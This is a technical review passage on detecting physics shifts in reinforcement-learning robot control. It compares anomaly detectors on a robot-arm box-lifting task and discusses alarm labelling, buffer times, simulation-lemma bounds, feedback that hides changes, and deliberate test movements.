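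Two shifts that are mild on their own can also be harmful together. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained with parameters up to three times their defaults and tested with parameters up to 4.5 times. Returns mostly stayed high when one parameter went beyond the training range, but dropped sharply when two did. In CARL's Pendulum, by contrast, changes in gravity and length seemed to cancel out. A tester therefore can't predict the harm of combined shifts by adding up the harm each does alone.

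### What to count as harm

Lost return is the easiest measure because the simulator already computes it, but a reward function written for training may give little weight to safety. A failure rate is easier to interpret, provided the tester defines failure well. One criterion may not be enough, though. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) varied friction, damping and the masses of a legged robot and its cart, then measured how often the robot stayed up and how closely it kept to the commanded speed. One policy ended most of its episodes early. Another avoided falling but couldn't push the cart, so a test that counted only falls would have passed it.

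Haider and colleagues compared return, failures and dangerous events in one experiment. They trained a robot arm to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target point. The policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target, but not the box's weight. It loses one point for every step the box is away from the target. They counted any drop of more than 10 centimetres onto the table or floor as a safety-critical event. They ran 100 episodes in each environment.

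| Environment | Average return | Successes | Failures | Episodes with a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −6.96 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Box 20 times heavier | −19.41 | 82 | 18 | 30 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | −20.20 | 89 | 11 | 12 |
| Sphere instead of a box | −34.03 | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| Box moves at 0.25 m/s | −47.02 | 44 | 56 | 68 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | −48.52 | 14 | 86 | 52 |

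With the heavy box, only 18 episodes failed, but 30 included a dangerous drop. At least 12 successful episodes must therefore have included one, and in those the arm presumably picked the box up again. A tester who counted only failures would have missed these drops.

Return is also a poor measure of danger. The heavy box and the box near the edge gave almost the same return, but the heavy box caused two and a half times as many episodes with drops. The large box gave the lowest return, but the moving box caused more drops. At least 34 of the large box's 86 failures involved no dangerous drop, perhaps because the arm never lifted the box high enough for a drop to be dangerous.

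### Finding the last moment to step in

For an alarm at step $t_d$ and a critical event at step $t_c$, the buffer time is

$$t_b = t_c - t_d$$

A positive buffer time may not be enough, because stopping the arm one step before a drop may not prevent it. Haider and colleagues therefore searched for the last moment at which stopping would have helped. They took each episode that contained a drop, replayed it from the same starting conditions, and stopped the arm one step before the drop. If the drop still happened, they replayed the episode again, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the stop prevented the drop.

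Suppose a box drops at step 40, and step 21 is the last step at which stopping would prevent the drop. The required buffer is 19 steps. An alarm at step 25 has a buffer time of 15 steps, so it comes before the drop but four steps too late to prevent it.

With the heavy box, stopping could have prevented all 30 drops, but the stop had to come 18.9 steps early on average. The standard version of the task runs at 25 steps per second for 50 steps, so 18.9 steps is about three quarters of a second, or more than a third of an episode. The fall takes up only part of that time, less than four steps from 10 centimetres and about seven from 40 centimetres. The arm probably has to stop before it has lifted the box far, because the gripper may lose its hold on a heavy box even when the arm is still.

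If so, whether an alarm could help at all would depend on the state when the shift began. The box here was heavy from the start, so there was always a safe moment to stop, but a box that became heavy in mid-lift might fall even after an immediate stop.

The fallback, stopping the arm, could have prevented only 27 of the moving box's 68 drops. At 0.25 metres per second, the box travels 50 centimetres in a full episode, so it can slide off the table even if the arm never touches it.

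The search also assumes that if a stop at one step works, any earlier stop would work too. This is reasonable for the heavy box, which stays on the table if the arm never picks it up. It may be wrong for the moving box, because stopping after the gripper has caught the box could save it, while stopping earlier would let it slide away. It is more reliable to start the fallback at the step where the detector raised its alarm and check whether the drop still happens.

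### How many warnings come in time

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors, setting each one's threshold so that 99% of steps in separate clean runs scored below it. The first detector measures the distance from the current state to the nearest states in the training data. The second is an LSTM, a recurrent network that here predicts several states ahead, and the third is PEDM. The table lists their results in this order.

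| Shift | AUROC | Preventable drops | Average buffer needed (steps) | Drops with a timely alarm | Drop-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy box | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 | 30 of 30 | 18.9 | 10%, 13%, 43% | 40%, 54%, 56% |
| Box near edge | 0.83, 0.73, 0.77 | 11 of 12 | 9.9 | 92%, 67%, 75% | 86%, 70%, 52% |
| Sphere | 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 32 of 36 | 16.3 | 58%, 69%, 81% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
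| Moving box | 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 | 27 of 68 | 20.2 | 18%, 32%, 29% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Large box | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 51 of 52 | 12.6 | 83%, 94%, 98% | 100%, 98%, 98% |

For the heavy box, the detectors' AUROCs are nearly identical, but they warned in time of 3, 4 and 13 of the 30 drops. PEDM gave about four times as many timely warnings as the nearest-state detector. Thirty drops is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for PEDM's 43% warning rate is wide, from about 27% to 61%. Estimating rates for dangerous events precisely takes far more episodes than estimating AUROC precisely.

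The heavy box is hard to detect because it looks identical to the normal one until the gripper touches it. The large box is distinguishable from the first step onward because the policy observes the position of the box's centre, which is higher above the table for a taller box. In *RoboAda*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector that compares predicted and observed camera images. The detector separated shifted from normal episodes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 for weak motors and several other faults, but only 0.78 to 0.83 for payloads that act after the grasp.

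The large box was easy to detect, but the detectors raised an alarm in almost every episode whether or not the arm dropped it, so the alarms were not informative about danger. A program that always raised an alarm at the first step would do about as well on these two measures. It would differ from PEDM only on clean runs, which the last two columns leave out.

The threshold's 1% false alarm rate per step could also mean a false alarm in up to about 39% of clean 50-step episodes. The nearest-state detector's alarms in 40% of the drop-free heavy-box episodes may therefore have had little to do with the weight.

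Two details of the scoring affect the last two columns. In episodes with a drop, an alarm counts only if it comes before the deadline, but in episodes without one, an alarm at any step appears to count as false. This makes the detectors look worse at separating dangerous episodes from harmless ones. The timely-alarm rates also seem to include drops that stopping couldn't prevent, because the published percentages match whole numbers of episodes only if those drops are included. If so, no detector could score above 40% for the moving box. The LSTM's 32% corresponds to 22 drops, or 81% of the 27 preventable ones.

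### Which alarms should count as correct

The AUROCs in that table count every step under the new physics as anomalous, including steps before the arm reaches the box. The timely-alarm rates count only alarms that could have prevented a drop. Researchers disagree about which kind of label a test should use.

The best argument for labelling every step after the onset as shifted is that the dynamics have changed, and the simulator records exactly when. The label doesn't depend on the policy, the reward or the fallback, so different laboratories can compare their scores. This labelling also suits a detector that has to act before anyone knows the consequences. A slippery floor may be harmless while a robot walks straight and dangerous when it turns, so an alarm during the straight stretch is useful even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Haider and colleagues say that treating everything outside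 the training experience as unknown is perhaps the most appealing view for safety, because the evidence that the policy behaves well comes from training. They also call it very limiting, since it allows no generalisation.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) take the opposing view in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arguing that a monitor should reject a model's errors and accept its correct outputs, however unfamiliar the input. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. In their example, an image classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4% when the images become somewhat brighter. If every brighter image counts as anomalous, a detector that identifies them perfectly rejects about four correct answers for every error it catches. These false alarms make a system less available, and operators who see many of them may stop responding. Labelling inputs by whether they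 have shifted also ignores errors on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the error-based view and notes that classifiers usually make mistakes even on their own training data.

This argument is harder to apply to control than to images. An image classifier's answer can be checked immediately, but a robot's action may cause it to drop a box 20 steps later, and there is usually no list of correct actions to check against. Haider and colleagues needed replays and a specific fallback to decide which alarms came in time. A different fallback, such as lowering the box gently to the table, would change the deadlines and therefore the scores, even if the detector raised the same alarms.

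The experiment's conclusion depends on the choice of label. When every shifted step is labelled anomalous, the three detectors perform almost equally, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. When the labels are based on preventing drops, PEDM performs best, raising timely alarms for 65% of drops on average, compared with 52% and 55% for the others. All three also look far less useful with these labels, because they raise alarms in more than 80% of drop-free episodes on average. The large box is an almost solved problem under the first labelling, but under the second an alarm gives almost no information about danger.

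*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for an aircraft's runway detector into three types. One checks that operating conditions are within the design limits, one checks for inputs unlike the training data, and one checks for signs that the model itself is behaving abnormally. The paper treats these as separate but complementary.

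For a physics-shift test, the tester can likewise report both scores, since they measure different things. The label based on the change is better for comparing detectors, but it should leave out steps on which the new physics can't yet affect the motion. Such steps can lower the score of even a good detector, as with the main-engine fault in OOD-RL-Bench. PEDM's score of 0.78 for the heavy box may partly reflect how long the arm takes to reach the box.

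The label based on harm is better for deciding whether to install the monitor. With the heavy box, PEDM gave a timely alarm for 13 drops and raised an alarm in about 39 of the 70 drop-free episodes. If every alarm stops the arm, the monitor interrupts about three drop-free episodes for each drop it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a drop does more harm than about three interruptions. For the nearest-state detector, the figure is about nine.

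## Why a small change can go unnoticed and still do damage

Detectors warned too late in most cases even when a box was twenty times heavier than normal. A small change can be harder to catch because the policy partly corrects for it, which removes much of the evidence.

### Feedback hides the change

Suppose a robot arm holds a tool at a fixed angle. This takes 10 newton metres of torque, and the motor can supply at most 15. The load then grows by 40%. The arm sags slightly, the policy responds with more torque, and the arm comes to rest near the old angle with the motor supplying 14. The recorded angle and velocity look almost normal, but the motor's reserve has shrunk from 5 newton metres to 1. A previously harmless bump that takes 2 extra newton metres to resist would now make the arm drop.

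A frozen policy that maps the current state to an action can't fully cancel the load's effect, because it supplies more torque only when the state changes. If it adds 100 newton metres per radian of error, the extra 4 newton metres require a sag of 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. A stiffer policy would leave a smaller sag. A controller that also keeps a running total of past errors, as many industrial ones do, can remove the sag entirely.

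Control textbooks contain more extreme examples. Take two systems with output $y$ and command $u$:

$$\dot y = -y + 100u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot y = +y + 100u$$

Under a constant command, the first system settles and the second runs away. With the feedback rule $u = 1 - y$, which pushes the output toward 1, the first settles at 0.990 and the second at 1.010, both within a few hundredths of a second. A detector that receives only the output would find a 2% difference between a stable system and an unstable one. The commands differ much more clearly, settling at +0.0099 in the first system and −0.0101 in the second. If the motor cuts out, the first system drifts back to zero and the second runs away.

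### Small errors add up over an episode

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much return a change in the transition probabilities can cost. It compares the same policy in two environments, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities in any state, summed over all next states. Half of $\epsilon$ is then the share of probability that the shift moves elsewhere. A physics shift leaves the reward function alone, so the lemma's term for reward errors drops out. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the bound for discounted returns and for episodes of $H$ steps:

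$$|V - V'| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |V - V'| \le \frac{\epsilon\,H(H-1)}{4}$$

Here $V$ and $V'$ are the expected returns under the old and new physics, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. For a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the possible loss grows with the square of this horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles both the number of steps on which an error can occur and the number of later steps each error can spoil.

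Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is too loose over long horizons, because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Their tighter version for an episode of $H$ steps is

$$|V - V'| \le H - \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(1 - \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^H\right)$$

The table applies both to a 500-step episode worth at most 500 points.

| Probability moved per step | Standard bound on lost return | Tight bound |
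|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 106 |
| 1% | 1,248 | 401 |

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state case to prove that no smaller bound holds in general. The states can be pictured as a robot standing, which earns one point per step, or lying on the ground, which earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Under the old physics the robot never falls, and under the new physics it falls with probability $\epsilon/2$ per step. If that probability is 0.1%, it loses an average of 106 of its 500 points. Every transition before the fall is identical to a normal one, so no detector could warn of it. Real falls usually develop over several steps, which gives a detector some evidence to work with.

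The lemma gives an upper limit on the loss, so a real policy may lose far less. It is also nearly useless for a simulator without randomness, where each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Even a tiny shift in that next state moves all of the probability, so a policy could lose every point after the first without violating the bound.

For such simulators it is more useful to track the size of the displacement. Suppose the new physics adds a displacement $d$ at every step, while the body and policy together multiply any existing displacement by a factor $L$. After $n$ steps the total is

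$$d\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

If $L$ is below 1, the policy keeps shrinking old errors and the total error never exceeds $d/(1-L)$. If $L$ is exactly 1, the total grows steadily, and if $L$ is above 1, it grows exponentially. A shift does the most damage when it raises $L$ itself past 1.

### Thresholds

The residual usually grows smoothly with the size of a shift, but the harm can increase abruptly, as with the foot that holds at half the normal friction but slips at 0.3 times normal. Torque limits can have the same effect. In Gymnasium's Pendulum, the motor can push a resting rod back upright from any lean up to 23.6 degrees. With 10% more gravity, the limit drops to 21.3 degrees. A rod that comes to rest at 20 degrees recovers under either gravity, but one at 22.5 degrees falls under the higher gravity, and the policy has to swing it up again.

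Feedback can also create a stability threshold that doesn't exist without it. A sluggish motor, for example, might add two lags of 0.025 seconds each to the stable system from the textbook example. Without feedback, the outputs with and without the lags never differ by more than 5% of the final value under a constant command, so a tester who compared only these recordings would probably call the change negligible. With feedback, the original system settles at once, but the lagged one oscillates more and more widely because each correction arrives too late. The lagged system would have stayed stable if the factor of 100 in its equation had been below about 84.

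### A pendulum that slowly loses its balance

An inverted pendulum shows how these mechanisms combine. A mass of 1 sits at the end of a weightless rod of length 1. The controller applies a torque of 10.3 times the angle plus 2 times the angular velocity, both opposing the motion:

$$\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - 10.3\,\theta - 2\,\dot\theta$$

For small leans, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. With gravity at 9.8, the controller's correction therefore exceeds gravity's pull by $0.5\,\theta$, and a lean halves about every 2.4 seconds. If gravity rises by 7%, to 10.486, its pull exceeds the correction by $0.186\,\theta$. The upright position is then unstable, but a lean doubles only about every 7.8 seconds. The instability begins when gravity passes 10.3, about 5% above normal.

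With 0.02-second steps, the factor $L$ for a slowly changing lean rises from 0.994 to 1.002. At a lean of 0.01 radians, the extra gravity changes the angular velocity by about 0.00014 radians per second in each step. That is less than a tenth of the effect of the CartPole gravity shift, which was already hard to detect.

If the pendulum starts at rest with that lean, it leans about 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees, after 10 seconds. A test that stopped there, after 500 steps, would record almost no harm. The lean reaches 12 degrees, the limit used in CartPole, after about 37 seconds. The pendulum eventually comes to rest leaning about 19 degrees instead of toppling, because the corrective torque grows in proportion to the angle while gravity's pull grows more slowly.

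Even an ideal detector that used only one-step residuals would typically raise its alarm just three to seven seconds before the pendulum passes 12 degrees. This assumes that its prediction errors are independent, with the standard deviation of 0.01 radians per second used for CartPole, and that the tester accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps. Under these assumptions, the earlier delay calculation puts the alarm at 30 to 34 seconds, when the pendulum already leans 7 to 10 degrees.

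Doubling the controller's response to the angle would remove the danger, since the new value, 20.6, is well above either value of gravity. But at any given lean, the extra gravity would change the next step by exactly the same amount as before, so one-step residuals can't show which of the two pendulums is at risk of falling. With the stronger controller, the change would still go unnoticed, but it would be harmless because the system is far from its threshold.

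### Whether the harm shows in time

If the reward depends only on states and actions that the detector receives, harm eventually shows in the detector's data. Suppose the return lies between 0 and 500 and a shift lowers its average by 125. Then, for some cut-off, the share of episodes with a return below it is at least 25 percentage points higher among shifted episodes than among clean ones. The return can therefore help detect the shift, but only after the episode has ended, and a useful monitor needs evidence while there is still time to act.

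Some harm also never appears in the state vector. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that slight disturbances can put dangerous strain on other parts of a robot. For example, if a gearbox overheated while the joint followed its normal path, a record of angles and velocities would not show it.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) is much more optimistic about detecting changes with a critic, a network that estimates the future return of each action. It claims to prove that any change in the dynamics forces at least a proportional change in the values a critic would learn, "guaranteeing detectability via variance". But the proof treats an upper bound on the change in values as a lower bound. In Gymnasium's Pendulum, for example, a rod 10% longer than normal, with a mass of 0.826 and gravity of 11, moves exactly like the normal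 rod, so the correct values don't change at all.

Like other uncertainty-based scores, the critic's variance can't rise until the robot reaches unfamiliar states. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* similarly argues that methods that measure uncertainty in the values can handle randomness in the environment but can't detect perturbations.

### Many misses come from weak detectors

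Detectors can miss shifts that aren't subtle. Mittag and colleagues report that the detector based on time-series statistics took an average of 49 steps to raise its first alarm across the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench, while PEDM took 272.

The gap can be just as wide in AUROC. In the arm task Pusher, Aljaafari and colleagues tested a minor change in the factor that multiplies the policy's commands. PEDM scored 0.50, no better than chance, while DEXTER scored 0.84 and DEEDEE 0.85. Part of that advantage may come from scores that drift during an episode. Still, anyone who tested only PEDM would have concluded that the shift was undetectable.

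The clearest case is a hardware test in *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026), which recorded a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in 15 normal runs and 63 runs with problems such as pushes, added loads, motor failures and delays. Three established detectors caught between 16 and 18 of the 63. RAPT, a recurrent network that learns normal movement from simulation, caught 54, or 56 with an added check for readings outside the normal range. It raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs, fewer than the other detectors. It also revealed a mistake in the robot's setup, where the position controller for one wrist was too weak.

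RAPT seems to have had more trouble with milder faults, though. Many of the faulty runs ended early for safety, which left their recordings too short for a fourth detector. In the runs that were long enough, RAPT's detection rate was 67%, compared with 86% overall. The faults in those runs presumably didn't threaten the robot quickly. Munn and colleagues don't report whether the faults RAPT missed did any damage.

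### How often anyone has measured it

Very little direct evidence supports the claim that small shifts are often undetectable yet harmful. Nasvytis and colleagues write that disturbances too slight for one-step detectors can cause significant damage over a long period, but they tested detection and did not measure the damage. Neither Aljaafari and colleagues nor Mittag and colleagues report how much their physics shifts reduce return.

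A few studies measure both detection and damage, but mostly for large changes, such as Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's extreme settings or Haider and colleagues' heavy box. Danesh and Fern come closest to showing that a small change can go unnoticed and still do damage, with their small but damaging gravity shifts. Their detectors did respond to dynamics shifts, though, so "hard to detect reliably" would be fairer than "undetectable".

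The mechanisms are sound, and the pendulum shows that a small shift can be both missed and harmful. But none of these studies reports how many small shifts were both when tested with a strong detector and matched clean runs, so the word "often" is not based on a measured frequency. A sweep that recorded lost return and timely alarms at every shift size, for several policies, would provide one.

### Longer windows

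The simplest remedy is to compare predictions over a longer period. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.01 radians and the detector predicts its motion five seconds ahead, using a model of both the physics and the policy. The lean should shrink to about 0.003 radians under normal gravity, but it grows to about 0.015 under the new gravity. Angle readings accurate to 0.001 radians would make that difference obvious, even though it was almost undetectable after a single step.

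The window delays detection by 250 steps. That is soon enough for the pendulum, whose lean takes 7.8 seconds to double, but too late for a walking robot that falls within half a second. When Nasvytis and colleagues applied a severe constant force in CartPole, DEXTER, which uses a window, took an average of 200 steps (the length of an episode) to raise an alarm, while PEDM took 1.1. They suggest combining the two kinds of detector and using windows of several lengths.

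Adding up evidence also works only if the underlying score responds to the shift. Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to suit gradual scaling, which imitates a joint that stiffens or loses its lubricant. CUSUM didn't give the best ranking for that fault, and its average AUROC over all nine faults was 0.495, no better than chance.

Averaging can also hide a small change by mixing one affected joint with many normal ones. When Munn and colleagues scored each sensor channel separately and took the largest value, their detection score rose by 14.3% compared with averaging, the largest gain from any design choice they tested. But scoring dozens of channels separately creates more chances for a false alarm. RAPT therefore sets each channel's threshold five standard deviations above the highest score in its calibration data, and a small persistent change may never reach it. Munn and colleagues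 acknowledge that cautious thresholds cause late or missed detections.

### Models that use the action

In the arm example, feedback restores the angle but not the torque. A model that predicts the next state from both the state and the action would predict that 14 newton metres lifts the arm. Because the arm stays still, the prediction error lasts as long as the extra load does. DEXTER and DEEDEE don't use the action, so they would have to detect the load from the arm's brief sag.

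Delayed sensor readings in OOD-RL-Bench show the same advantage. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar states will miss the delay. PEDM, which checks each transition against the action, was the best at ranking delayed steps above clean ones, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the delayed steps would also have flagged 85% of the clean ones.

Gardille and Ahmad look for a consistent bias in their transition model, which is the right signal when individual residuals are tiny. However, their published abstract gives no figures for detection or harm.

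Such a model has to be accurate, because its own errors can be larger than the effect of the change. Suppose the detector uses the pendulum's recorded torques to predict one second ahead. The policy can't correct this prediction, so the effect of the extra gravity grows to about 0.007 radians. But an error of 0.01 radians per second in the starting velocity grows to about 0.037 radians over the same second, because an inverted pendulum amplifies errors. Munn and colleagues found that using the action helped when the humanoid walked at a commanded speed, but a model that only reconstructed the readings worked better for dancing and throwing.

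### Deliberate test movements

A policy may never perform the movement that would expose a change. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft with a failed engine. A controller trained on varying crosswinds might treat the failure as wind and increase the fuel flow. A pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side, notice how poorly it responds, and suspect the engine.

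Their method automates that kind of experiment. The agent trains in environments where some factors vary, such as the mass of a block, while others stay fixed, such as the condition of the motors. In a new environment it proceeds as follows:

1. It infers which training environments the new one resembles. If it fails to lift a block, for example, it picks out the environments with heavy blocks. These form the "belief set".
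2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the observations from the belief set and the new environment into two groups. The search rewards a large distance between the groups and a small spread within each.
3. If the new environment ends up alone in its group, the agent concludes that a factor it had always known as fixed has changed.

If the block really is heavy, it should behave like the other heavy blocks and stay grouped with them. If a motor is broken, some movement should distinguish the new environment from the others.

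Sontakke and colleagues tested a detection method on a three-fingered robot and on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with ten random seeds per setting. On the three-fingered robot, the method raised no false alarms and detected every change in how often the sensors reported, but it reliably detected changes in motor damping or block mass only when they were large. Wind was fairly easy to detect, especially for HalfCheetah. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, detection was poor at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal mass. Changes in gravity were the hardest to detect, and the method had limited success when gravity was close to 9.8.

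The method was therefore weakest on small shifts, probably because the environments in the belief set already differ from one another. If a small change in gravity alters the observations less than those differences do, the new environment won't form its own group.

The movements were sensible experiments. The robot learned to fall freely, which tests gravity regardless of the robot's mass. It also learned to do headstands, which test its mass regardless of friction because they avoid sliding along the ground. But a robot can't run while doing a headstand, and a real one might break. Sontakke and colleagues don't report how much return the robot lost or how much damage the experiments did. The search for these movements also needs repeated attempts in the new environment, so it suits a check before work starts better than an alarm during an episode.

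A much smaller movement would help with the pendulum. Nudging it to a lean of 0.1 radians makes the effect of the extra gravity on each step ten times as large as at 0.01. With the same prediction errors as before, an ideal detector would raise its alarm after about 7 to 10 seconds instead of 30 to 34. The pendulum would return to upright under normal gravity, but under the new gravity it keeps leaning further and, without intervention, passes 12 degrees after about 11 seconds instead of 37. The alarm therefore comes sooner but gives only one to four seconds of warning, instead of three to seven. A robot can make such movements where a failure would do little harm, for instance before it starts work, but they won't reveal a load that it picks up later.
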